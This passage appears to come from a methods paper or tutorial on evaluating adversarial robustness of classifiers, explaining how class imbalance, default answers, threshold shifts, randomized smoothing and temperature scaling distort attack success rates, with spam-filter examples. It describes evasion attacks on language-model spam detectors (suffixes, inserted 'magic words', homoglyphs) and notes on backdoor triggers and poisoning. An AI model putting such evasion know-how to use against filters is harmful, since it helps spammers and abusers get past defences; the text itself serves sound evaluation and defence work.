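No term in the sum can be negative, so S_c can't exceed S/w_c. A reader who knows the weights can use this limit to check what a headline rate rules out. For spam in this example the limit is above 100%, so the headline rate is compatible with every spam message getting through. The overall rate would have to be below about 2.1% to guarantee a spam rate of at most 50%.

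Real spam data has similar weights. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise spam text messages. It correctly classified 485 ham and 66 spam messages out of 558 in the test set, which gives spam a weight of 12%. They tried simple edits on a handful of spam messages and reported no overall rate. An attack that got all 66 spam messages past this filter and changed nothing else would have a success rate of 12%, and robust accuracy would still be 87%.

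Reversing the shares has the opposite effect. With 930 correctly classified spam messages and 40 correctly classified ham messages, the same class-wise rates give an overall rate of 86.3%. This figure would badly mislead an operator who mainly worries about losing legitimate mail, because 99% of the ham survives.

The headline rate can also be high because the attack flips a class that no attacker cares about. If it flips 90% of 930 ham messages and 1% of 40 spam messages, the overall rate is again 86.3%, although spammers gain almost nothing. Something like this happened in Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiment, where at least 88% of the successful attacks on BERT made it label a non-toxic comment as toxic, which doesn't help anyone trying to post abuse.

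### Imbalance in training, in testing and among the attacked inputs

People use "label imbalance" for three different things, and each enters the rate in its own way.

Imbalance in the training set affects where the classifier's decision boundary lies, and therefore the clean accuracy A_c and the attack success rate S_c of each class.

Imbalance in the test set does not change the classifier, so every A_c and S_c stays the same apart from sampling error. Only the class weights in the headline rate change.

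Imbalance among the attacked inputs depends on both. If π_c is class c's share of the test set, then

w_c = π_c A_c/A.

A balanced test set therefore doesn't guarantee equal weights. If a filter gets 98% of ham and 40% of spam right on such a set, spam has a weight of only 29%. A defence can also lower S by getting worse at recognising the class that is easiest to attack. If the filter in the first example caught 20 spam messages instead of 40, the overall rate would fall from 4.7% to 2.9% with no change in either class-wise rate.

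Changing only the class mix can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose an attack flips 2% of ham and 60% of spam under defence X, and 8% of ham and 20% of spam under defence Y. If spam makes up 5% of the test set, X has the lower overall flip rate, 4.9% against 8.6%. If the classes are balanced, Y has the lower rate, 14% against 31%. The rates are equal when spam makes up about 13% of the test set, so tests on typical inbox data and on balanced data would rank the defences in opposite orders.

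In *TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the ranking of two defences depends on whether accuracy is averaged over images or over classes. The paper tests them on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. "Long-tailed" means that a few classes have many training images and the rest have progressively fewer. One defence is ordinary adversarial training. The other, AT-BSL, adds a bonus to each class's score during training. The bonus grows with the size of the class, so the network has to learn to score rare classes higher by itself. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, ordinary adversarial training had the higher robust accuracy over all test images, 36.1% against 35.0%. When every class counted equally, AT-BSL was ahead, 25.3% against 24.3%.

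Their results are more striking at higher imbalance ratios. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for AT-BSL and their own method, TAET, which starts with ordinary training, then switches to adversarial training with a loss that evens out the classes.

| Imbalance ratio | AT-BSL, all images | AT-BSL, mean of classes | TAET, all images | TAET, mean of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35.0% | 25.3% | 37.1% | 30.6% |
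| 20 | 36.4% | 21.5% | 39.9% | 27.8% |
| 50 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 44.6% | 25.3% |
| 100 | 45.8% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 23.0% |

Both defences seem to get more robust over all images as the training data becomes more imbalanced, while their robustness averaged across classes falls. This can only happen if the test set is imbalanced too. The percentages that Wang and colleagues report for the five rarest classes at a ratio of 10 fit test classes that shrink from 278 images to 100, the same proportions as in training. If the test sets at other ratios follow the same pattern, always predicting the largest class would score about 24% at a ratio of 10 and 40% at a ratio of 100, a faster rise than either defence shows.

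Malware researchers must also choose a test mix. *KuafuDet* is a detector designed to resist poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data. *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2017) reports that KuafuDet's accuracy stays above 90% as the mix goes from 1 to 50 benign apps per malicious app. Cross-validation should give the test data the same mix, so at 50 to 1 a detector that always answered "benign" would be 98% accurate.

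*On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022), which studies Windows malware without adversarial attacks, found that some detectors' measured performance dropped as the share of benign files rose above one half, but barely changed beyond eight benign files per malicious file. The paper concludes that a representative test with 5,000 malware samples needs about 40,000 benign files, rather than the 150,000 or more needed to match the 3% share of malware in the wild. An evaluator who reports results for each class may not need to match any particular mix, because readers can use the weighted mean to convert those results to any mix.

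### Whether imbalance makes a classifier less robust

The problems described so far can occur even when the classifier is sound. But there is good evidence that training on classes of unequal size makes the rare classes easier to attack, and that adversarial training can make this worse.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, proved this for a simple model with two classes. Each input has n features, which are normally distributed with variance 1 around +η for the common class and −η for the rare one. The common class is r times as frequent, and the attacker can shift each feature by up to ε, which is smaller than η. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the rare class's robust error is

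- Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln r/(2√n·η)) for the classifier with the best clean accuracy;
- Φ(−√n(η − ε) + ln r/(2√n(η − ε))) for the classifier with the best robust accuracy.

The two expressions differ only in the last denominator. Since η − ε is smaller than η, the second error is larger whenever the classes are unequal. This is the same boundary shift that Dobriban and colleagues derived, described here by its effect on the class it disadvantages.

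Cho and colleagues illustrated the result with n = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5. Putting these values and r = 5 into the formulas gives the following:

| | Best clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| S, overall | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| S, common class | 7.9% | 2.7% |
| S, rare class | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| R, overall | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| R, rare class | 55.5% | 33.3% |

Both headline numbers improve, but the defence makes the rare class much easier to attack. If that class is spam, spammers can evade the filter more easily.

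Cho and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted logistic regressions to data sampled from this model. They then trained networks on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and tested them against a small attack that could change each pixel by up to 2/255. The adversarially trained network was more robust overall, but the ordinary network was more robust on the rarest class. The usual limit is 8/255, at which an ordinary network would probably get almost nothing right in any class.

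The main comparison used the usual budget and an imbalance ratio of 50. The table gives each method's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, at the method's best point in training. S is calculated from the accuracies as 1 − R/A.

| Method | A | R | S | A, rarest class | R, rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.7% | 29.3% | 44.4% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| AWP | 51.7% | 32.4% | 37.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
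| AT-BSL | 68.4% | 35.9% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 22.0% |
| RoBal | 70.5% | 35.3% | 49.9% | 70.4% | 33.1% |
| Self-distillation | 70.8% | 38.9% | 45.1% | 73.8% | 36.9% |

AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, has the lowest attack success rate of the five methods, but under attack it correctly classifies only two in a thousand images of the rarest class. The three methods designed for imbalanced classes have higher attack success rates than AWP, although they also have higher accuracy on every accuracy measure in the table.

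The rarest class's rate of 96% hardly affects AWP's average because the class has so little weight. If Cho and colleagues used CIFAR-10's usual test set, in which all ten classes are the same size, this class makes up 10% of the test images but only about 1% of those that AWP classifies correctly.

The last row is Cho and colleagues' method. They first train a "teacher" network on a balanced version of the data, then train the main network partly to match the teacher's outputs. In their abstract, they claim a gain of 20.3 percentage points on the rarest class, but this compares the networks at the end of training, when RoBal had got much worse. At each method's best point in training, the lead over RoBal is 3.8 points.

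Part of the harm to rare classes could come from a shortage of examples. In most of these experiments a higher imbalance ratio also means fewer images of the rare classes, and any network would struggle to learn a class from a few dozen images. Cho and colleagues trained their teacher on a set balanced by repeating images of rare classes and dropping images of common ones, which added no new examples of the rare classes. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ordinary adversarial training on this set raised robust accuracy on the ten rarest classes from 7.7% to 14.1%, while overall robust accuracy fell from 17.3% to 14.9%. The training schedule also differed and may explain some of the change, but the result suggests that the balance between classes matters as well as the number of examples.

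### Adapting the perturbation to the class

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, point out that a real attacker can ignore class frequencies and target the rare classes directly. They therefore change the attack used in training, setting a higher limit on perturbation size for rare classes and a lower one for common classes. A higher limit requires the decision boundary to stay further from the training image. In their settings for CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50, the limit ranges from 0.7 times the usual value for the largest class to about 1.6 times for the smallest. They also raise all the limits gradually from zero during the first part of training.

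They report averages over three randomly drawn training sets. In the table, "rare classes" means the eight smallest of the ten.

| Method | R at ratio 10, all classes | R at ratio 10, rare classes | R at ratio 100, all classes | R at ratio 100, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 35.1% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
| with adapted perturbations | 37.2% | 28.1% | 27.2% | 13.7% |
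| AT-BSL | 46.4% | 39.9% | 34.9% | 26.4% |
| with adapted perturbations | 48.9% | 44.4% | 39.3% | 32.3% |

In contrast, the averages in the first row imply that robust accuracy on the two largest classes rose from about 78% at a ratio of 10 to 82% at a ratio of 100. An evaluator who tested mostly on those two classes would conclude that imbalance improves robustness.

The theory behind the method assumes a linear classifier and normally distributed data, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues don't claim that their budget formula holds in general. The experiments support the direction of the adjustment more than its exact size.

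Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, found that attacked images from rare classes are often misclassified as common classes, especially ones the network has trouble telling apart from the rare class. They add a penalty for specific pairs of classes that the network confuses under attack. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, adding this penalty to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy from 26.3% to 35.3% overall and from 13.2% to 27.9% on the rare classes.

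The studies disagree about which remedy is best. Wang and colleagues found that TAET did better than AT-BSL. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, who used a larger network and trained AT-BSL with extra data augmentation, found AT-BSL ahead by four points at a ratio of 10. Zhao and colleagues found TAET ahead of AT-BSL by 1.3 points, with RoBal marginally better than both. But all three groups found a large gap between the rare classes and the average.

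It is less certain that adversarial training always widens that gap. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) measured how much more unequal clean accuracy became across classes when adversarial training replaced ordinary training. Adversarial training always increased the inequality on unbalanced data. The increase grew with the imbalance ratio on synthetic data and MNIST, but not on CIFAR, where the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the minority class was already close to zero, so adversarial training could not lower it much further.

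Wang and colleagues also saw a model collapse completely. When they used AT-BSL to train a vision transformer, a different kind of network, at a ratio of 10, its mean class accuracy was exactly 10.00% on clean images and under every attack they reported. With ten classes, a model would get this score by giving the same answer for every image.

### What carries over to text and malware

The weighted mean is arithmetic, so it also applies to text. The evidence on how imbalance affects training is less direct, because most of it comes from image networks trained from scratch, with imbalance ratios of up to 100. Text classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model and may need far fewer examples of a rare class. For example, Hummel and colleagues' DistilBERT model detected 93% of unaltered spam after one pass through the training data, although ham outnumbered spam by about seven to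 one.

*Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification* (2021) provides some direct evidence for text. It studies classifiers that choose several labels for each text from a very large set, in which most labels are rare. Its attacks, on two models and two datasets, counted as successful only if the altered text stayed similar in meaning and less than 10% of it had changed. Attacks on rare labels succeeded more often than attacks on common ones, with a gap of more than 30% in every case. Training with a loss that gave rare labels more weight made those labels significantly more robust. This supports the view that the training mix causes part of the problem in text too, though two-class spam filtering is a rather different task.

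*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares altered inputs on one model and uses them against another. When the minority class made up 20% of the data, attacks on minority inputs worked whatever class mix the attacker's own model was trained on, but disguising a majority input as a minority one was extremely difficult. The paper warns that this could matter for malware and hate-speech detection, where the harmful class is usually the minority.

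In text classification, the majority class can also be vulnerable to attack. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's attack caused at least 65% of the non-toxic comments in the Jigsaw sample to be classified as toxic. It may be easier for a word-substitution attack to add one suspicious word than to remove every sign of abuse, which would work against the effect of imbalance. An evaluator therefore needs to test both classes, because the class shares alone don't show which is weaker.

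### How much a small class can establish

A rate measured on the rare class alone is less precise because it uses fewer inputs. In the first example, the overall rate is based on 970 messages and has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 6.2%. The spam rate of 90% is based on 40 messages and has an interval of 77% to 96%.

A rate of zero needs particular care. Suppose an attack fails on all 50 spam messages that a filter classifies correctly. If the true success rate is p and the messages are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

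p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For zero successes in n = 50 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is 5.8%, or 6% using the approximation 3/n. The attack could therefore still work about once in every 17 attempts, which would give someone who sends thousands of messages many successes.

That bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. The usual two-sided exact interval, the Clopper-Pearson interval, allows 2.5% at each end. For zero successes, 0.025 therefore replaces 0.05, and the upper limit becomes 7.1%. For x successes, the lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of x or fewer is 2.5%.

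The Wilson interval is a good approximation that needs no special software. With p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For zero successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is useless here because it gives an interval from zero to zero.

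| Correct inputs attacked, no successes | One-sided exact bound | Two-sided exact upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The sample size for a class's attack success rate is the number of inputs in that class that the model classifies correctly. If a filter catches only 10 of 400 spam messages and the attack fails on all 10, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate for a class is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 correctly classified inputs from that class, and the attack must fail on all of them.

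These intervals account for sampling error but not for the weakness of the attack. They also require the messages to be independent, but spam tends to arrive in batches of nearly identical ones. Testing a filter on 50 copies of one advertisement reveals little more than testing it on a single copy.

Small classes also make comparisons between defences uncertain. In Wang and colleagues' results at a ratio of 10, the rarest class is trucks, and the percentages fit a test class of 100 images. Under a PGD attack, AT-BSL classified 19% of them correctly and TAET 27%. The Wilson intervals, 12.5% to 27.8% and 19.3% to 36.4%, overlap considerably. A paired test, which uses only the images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly, might still show a difference. At a ratio of 100, the same proportions would leave 10 truck images, and each one would change the accuracy for that class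 by 10 points.

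## Decision boundaries that collapse for one class or only under attack

Some classifiers predict a fixed class only for text that looks tampered with. Unlike a constant classifier, they have normal clean accuracy on any mix of classes, so the problem shows up only on altered texts.

### A suffix that decides the answer

Suppose a spam filter answers "spam" whenever a message ends in a string of unrelated words, as messages do after a suffix attack. Every spam message with a suffix keeps its correct label, and every ham message with a suffix gets the wrong one. The class-wise attack success rates are therefore 0% for spam and 100% for ham, and the overall rate is

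S = w_ham × 1 + w_spam × 0 = C_ham/(C_ham + C_spam),

which is just ham's share of the correctly classified messages.

| Correctly classified messages under attack | Overall attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Spam only | 0% |
| 95% spam, 5% ham | 5% |
| Half spam, half ham | 50% |
| 5% spam, 95% ham | 95% |
| Ham only | 100% |

Every row shows the same filter, which ignores the content of the attacked messages. Someone who tested it only on spam would report a perfect defence, while someone who tested it on a typical inbox would conclude that it had failed almost completely and would miss that no spam got through.

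Adversarial training can teach this rule if the attacked training examples come mostly from one class. Let m be the share of ham among them. A model that looks only at the suffix does best by giving each of these texts a probability of 1 − m of being spam, and its average cross-entropy loss on them is then

−(1 − m) ln(1 − m) − m ln m.

If m is one half, this loss is 0.69, and the model can lower it a lot by using the message. If m is 5%, the loss is only 0.20. If every attacked example is spam, the loss is zero, so the attacked examples don't train the model to use anything except the suffix.

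Backdoor attacks rely on the same mechanism. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to a few training images and gives them all the same label. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains, the trained model gives that label to any input with the trigger. A defender who attacks only spam and adds the resulting examples to the training set could plant such a trigger by accident.

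The training examples can also become lopsided when the defender attacks both classes, because some training procedures keep only the attacks that succeed. If a defender attacks 1,000 messages of each class and succeeds on 90% of the spam and 5% of the ham, 900 of the 950 new training examples will be spam.

### Evidence from spam filters

The filter above is a derivation. No experiment described here has shown the full pattern of 0% on one class and 100% on the other, but some used training data that could produce it, and others showed parts of it.

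Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained their own detectors for spam text messages and then hardened them with adversarial training. They altered a tenth of the spam in their test set with the attacks under study and added the results to the training data, so every added example was spam. To measure robustness, they built attacked texts from a separate sample of 300 spam messages. High accuracy on those texts could mean that the model had learned to recognise spam despite the alterations, or that it had learned to treat odd characters as a sign of spam.

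Their main finding about generalisation is that the hardened models resisted new attacks similar to those in training, but did much worse against homoglyphs, which are characters from another script that look like ordinary letters. This doesn't settle whether the models had learned to read misspelled words or merely to flag misspellings, because either kind of model might well fail on Cyrillic letters.

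One of the ready-made detectors they tested, a BERT model from the public repository Hugging Face, correctly classified 78.3% of the spam sample before any edits and 89.0% after the attack inserted a random letter into common spam words. All six kinds of visible edit raised its accuracy, by between 2 and 11 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that the model treats misspelling as evidence of spam. If so, the same edits would probably push legitimate messages towards "spam" as well, but these figures cover only spam and can't confirm this.

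A fixed answer can also favour the attacker. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports attacks that insert a "magic word" into emails from LingSpam, a public spam dataset. With the word at the start, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against both BERT and GPT-2. With the word at the end, it succeeded between 1.5% and 5.4% of the time, so an evaluator who tested only that position would have thought both classifiers were robust. The paper discusses its results in terms of false negatives, meaning spam that the filter lets through, so the fixed answer was apparently "ham", whatever the rest of the email contained.

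In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked a random subset of the data, so suffixes appeared on ham as well as spam. This makes the suffix rule much less likely. Clean accuracy usually stayed level or improved, and the attack success rate fell below 5%. A filter that labelled every email with a suffix as spam could have a rate that low only if ham made up less than 5% of the correctly classified emails.

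A model trained on both classes could in principle still learn to infer the label from the suffix, because a suffix that makes ham look like spam may differ from one that does the opposite. But Howe and colleagues optimised each new batch of suffixes against the current model, so their attack would have tended to find and exploit such a rule. Their models did learn something specific to the end of the text, since no model size reliably stayed robust when the attack put the same kind of string at the beginning.

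### Moving the decision threshold

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and simply moving that threshold can also make one class look robust. A spam filter with a lower threshold flags more messages, so a spammer has to lower a message's score further to get through, but the filter is no better at telling spam from legitimate messages.

The earlier filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 for ham and +2 for spam. A spammer can lower a message's score by 1.5. Someone who wants a legitimate message blocked can raise its score by the same amount.

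| Threshold | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught under attack | S, spam | Ham blocked, no attack | S, ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 29.2% |
| −1 | 99.9% | 93.3% | 6.6% | 15.9% | 63.3% |
| −2 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 50.0% | 86.6% |

Moving the threshold from 0 to −2 cuts the attack success rate on spam from 29% to under 1%, but the filter then blocks half of all legitimate mail even without an attack. In a typical inbox, with 50 attacked spam messages and 950 unaltered legitimate ones, moving the threshold only to −1 catches 12 more spam messages but blocks 129 more legitimate ones.

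The exchange rate follows from the distance D between the two class means. If the attacker can shift spam scores by ε and the operator wants to catch a share r of the attacked spam, the share of unaltered ham that the filter blocks is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(r) − (D − ε)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The attack reduces the effective distance between the classes from D to D − ε, and no threshold can restore it. In this example, catching 90% of attacked spam means blocking 11% of ham, and catching 99% means blocking 43%. If ε equals D, the filter blocks the same share of ham as it catches of spam, so it does no better than flagging messages at random.

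Unlike the suffix rule, a large threshold shift shows up in clean accuracy if the test set includes enough ham. For the inbox above, moving the threshold to −1 lowers clean accuracy from 97.7% to about 85%.

Voting among several classifiers works in a similar way. Salman and colleagues count how many detectors in an ensemble label a message as spam and compare three rules for flagging it: "minority" voting requires only one vote, "majority" voting requires more than half, and "consensus" requires all of them. Under minority voting, an attacker has to fool every detector at once to get spam through, but only one to get a legitimate message blocked.

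They found that minority voting was the most effective rule against attacks, particularly when the ensemble included an adversarially trained model. They also acknowledge that the ensembles that catch the most spam raise more false alarms. On unaltered ham, the false positive rates of their seven individual detectors range from 0.3% for BERT and several simpler models to 2.9% for a recurrent network. If all seven voted under the minority rule, the combined rate would be at least 2.9% and at most 6.4%, the sum of the individual rates, which is roughly 10 to 20 times the rate for BERT alone.

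Their tests of commercial services show that results on spam alone can mislead. Plino caught 83% of unaltered spam and OOPSpam caught 31%, but Plino also flagged 65% of legitimate messages, compared with 0.5% for OOPSpam. A large part of Plino's lead comes from flagging most messages, though the gap isn't purely a matter of thresholds because the two systems are different.

### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

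Unlike a failed attack, a certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the prediction. But the proof does not show that the prediction depends on the right content.

Randomized smoothing is a widely used way to get such proofs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, they make many copies, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each, and run them through the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

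With two classes, if the base classifier gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half, the smoothed prediction can't change for any perturbation shorter than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

This distance r is the certified radius. For example, if σ is 0.5 and 99% of the copies agree, r is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the observed p. An attacker who moves the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The damage is greatest if the region with the other label lies directly ahead, behind a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. In that case the share of copies with the winning label falls to

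Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds without any assumptions about the network.

For a constant base classifier, p is 1 and the certified radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use this case to show the limits of estimating p from a finite sample. If all n copies agree, the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. With 100,000 copies and a risk of 0.1%, the bound is 99.993% and the radius is about 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that any classifier can get from that many copies, and a constant classifier gets it on every input.

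Cohen and colleagues' main metric is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a constant classifier is easy to detect because it would score about 0.1%, whereas their best smoothed model scored 37% at a radius of 1. On a test set that is 95% ham, however, a constant "ham" filter would have a certified accuracy of 95% at every radius up to the sampling limit.

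### How noise can erase a class

Smoothing can also push a working classifier towards a constant answer. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing does this whenever a class has a bounded decision region, meaning one that fits inside a ball of finite radius.

They first replace the region with the smallest ball that contains it. This cannot reduce the class's share of noisy copies, because any copy that lands in the region also lands in the ball. An input's noisy copies are most likely to land in the ball when the input is at its centre. With c classes, a label needs at least 1/c of the copies to win. If the class's share is below 1/c at the centre, it is below 1/c everywhere else too, and the smoothed classifier never predicts the class.

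In d dimensions, noise typically moves a copy by about σ√d. A ball of radius ρ therefore loses most of the copies of its own centre once σ√d is larger than ρ. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the class disappears for certain when

σ > ρ√(c/d).

For two classes and a ball of radius 1, they calculated that it already disappears at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50.

Image data has many dimensions, but the distances between images also grow with the number of dimensions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all possible images fit in a ball of radius √d/2. With two classes, the formula then gives a noise limit of 0.707 at any resolution. Cohen and colleagues used noise levels up to 1. A real network's decision regions may extend well beyond the range of possible images, and then this limit does not apply. Unbounded regions that fit inside a narrow cone also shrink, but they never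 vanish.

Mohapatra and colleagues then measured class-wise accuracy on CIFAR-10, using networks trained on noisy images. They also reported the mean certified radius over correctly classified images only, and over all images with errors counted as zero. Dividing the second mean by the first gives the approximate accuracy in the last column.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images | Implied accuracy |
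|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 | 18% |

The mean radius over correct images rises in every row, while almost no images from the worst class are classified correctly. An attack success rate that leaves out misclassified inputs has the same problem.

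Averaging the certified radius over all images helps but does not rule out a constant classifier. With σ = 3 and Cohen and colleagues' sample size, a constant classifier could certify a radius of about 11.4 on the tenth of the images it gets right. Its mean radius over all images would be 1.1, more than twice the highest value for any network in the table.

The collapse was far worse for networks that had not been trained on noisy images. Without smoothing, their class-wise accuracies ranged from 78% to 96%. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten classes had an accuracy of zero and the best class had 98%, which is close to always predicting one class. This is limited evidence that decision regions shrink, because Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy images hardly overlap with ordinary ones, so a network that has never seen noise may give arbitrary answers.

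Training on noise tends to enlarge compact classes, which only partly offsets the shrinking. When Mohapatra and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies of each training image to 10 or 25, the gap between the best and worst classes narrowed in most cases. With 50 copies and σ = 0.5, the worst class fell to 0% while the best reached 87%.

Another possible remedy is to use less noise for images near a decision boundary. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) found that this can help, but the noise level can vary only slightly between neighbouring images. If 99.9% of a CIFAR-10 image's noisy copies get the same label, the method can't certify any neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of that image's. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. They conclude that their design eases some of the problems of ordinary smoothing but still needs improvement.

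### Smoothing a text classifier

Gaussian noise doesn't apply directly to words, but a text classifier can take the same kind of vote over copies of the text with words randomly deleted or replaced. The certificates then cover a number of changed words instead of a distance, and the proofs above don't apply as written. One class can disappear in this setting too, as a small example shows.

Suppose a filter answers "spam" only if a message contains all of three telltale words, and the smoothed version takes a majority vote over copies in which each word is deleted independently with probability q. If a spam message contains each of the three words once, all three remain in a share (1 − q)³ of its copies. This share is 34% at q = 30%, and it falls below half once q exceeds about 21%. Above that threshold, the smoothed filter labels every such message "ham".

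The filter classifies ham without the telltale words as ham in every copy, so these messages get the largest possible certificate. Reporting certificates only for correctly classified messages would make the filter look extremely robust.

The result depends on how the filter recognises spam. If it needed only one of five telltale words, 99.8% of the copies of a message containing all five would still count as spam at the same deletion rate. Smoothing is therefore most dangerous for a class that the classifier recognises by a rare combination of features, when the other class is the default.

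### When a fixed answer is a reasonable choice

A default answer to suspicious text can be justified. Few legitimate English messages contain words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a filter could reasonably treat messages with such words as spam. Salman and colleagues confirmed that homoglyphs survive delivery to Android phones and iPhones, so spammers can use them.

Suppose the operator of the working filter from earlier adds a rule that flags any message with mixed scripts, and 0.5% of the 950 ham messages trigger it. The rule blocks about five more legitimate messages, but it also catches every spam message that uses homoglyphs. Spammers are then better off sending the original text, even though the filter is no better at telling altered spam from altered ham.

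The same rule would be a poor choice for people who regularly write in two scripts. A rule against invisible characters would also flag legitimate text, because some emoji and several writing systems use them. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the type of message, so Salman and colleagues recommend different ensemble settings for banking messages and one-time passcodes, where that harm is high, than for traffic with a lot of marketing, where catching spam matters more.

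It also matters whether anyone benefits from triggering the default. Spammers don't, but on a social network someone might persuade other users to copy a phrase with hidden characters so that a moderation system removes those users' posts. The 100% attack success rate on harmless text would then measure a real attack.

A developer who chooses a default should say so and report how often it applies to unaltered texts of each class. Results under attack should also cover both classes and count answers from the default separately from answers from the classifier. An attack success rate of zero on spam is then a valid result for the whole system, but it gives no evidence that the classifier can label altered text correctly.

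Evaluators should treat abstentions the same way. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier abstains when the vote across noisy copies of an input is too close. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker can force many more abstentions, even within the certified radius, by pushing the vote towards an even split. If an operator sends every undecided message to the spam folder, abstentions become "spam" answers, and an evaluator should count those on legitimate messages as errors.

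## Confidence scores that leave the attack without a signal

Even a classifier with accurate and varied labels can get a low attack success rate if its confidence scores are nearly the same for every input. Most attacks on text keep whichever edits lower the true label's score the most. If the score is 100% after every edit, it doesn't show which edits to keep, and the search may stop before it finds one that changes the label.

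This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but hides the direction in which an attack should search. The name comes from attacks on images, which follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the loss fastest. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so attacks on text usually rely on changes in the score instead.

### How temperature hides differences between scores

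A neural classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits l₁, …, l_C into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c/T) / Σ exp(l_i/T).

T is the temperature, and it is normally 1. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the label is the same at every temperature. With two classes, the probability of the chosen label depends only on the gap d between the logits:

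P = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

Suppose a spammer wants to know which word of a message to replace. The table shows the filter's spam score for the original and for two edited versions.

| Version | Logits (spam, ham) | T = 1 | T = 0.01 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0, 1.0 | 88.1% | 100% | 50.00005% |
| "free" replaced | 2.7, 1.2 | 81.8% | 100% | 50.00004% |
| "today" replaced | 2.9, 1.0 | 87.0% | 100% | 50.00005% |

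At the normal temperature, replacing "free" lowers the score by six points and replacing "today" lowers it by one, so the spammer should start with "free". At T = 0.01, the gaps of 2.0 for the original message, 1.5 without "free" and 1.9 without "today" become 200, 150 and 190. Neural networks often use 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds any probability within about 0.000003% of 100% to exactly 100%, so the three scores are identical. At T = 1,000,000, the differences between the scores are close to the limit of what 32 bits can represent. The filter labels all three versions as spam at every temperature.

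With exact arithmetic, a two-class model would rank the edits in the same order at any temperature. The attack loses the ranking because of rounding.

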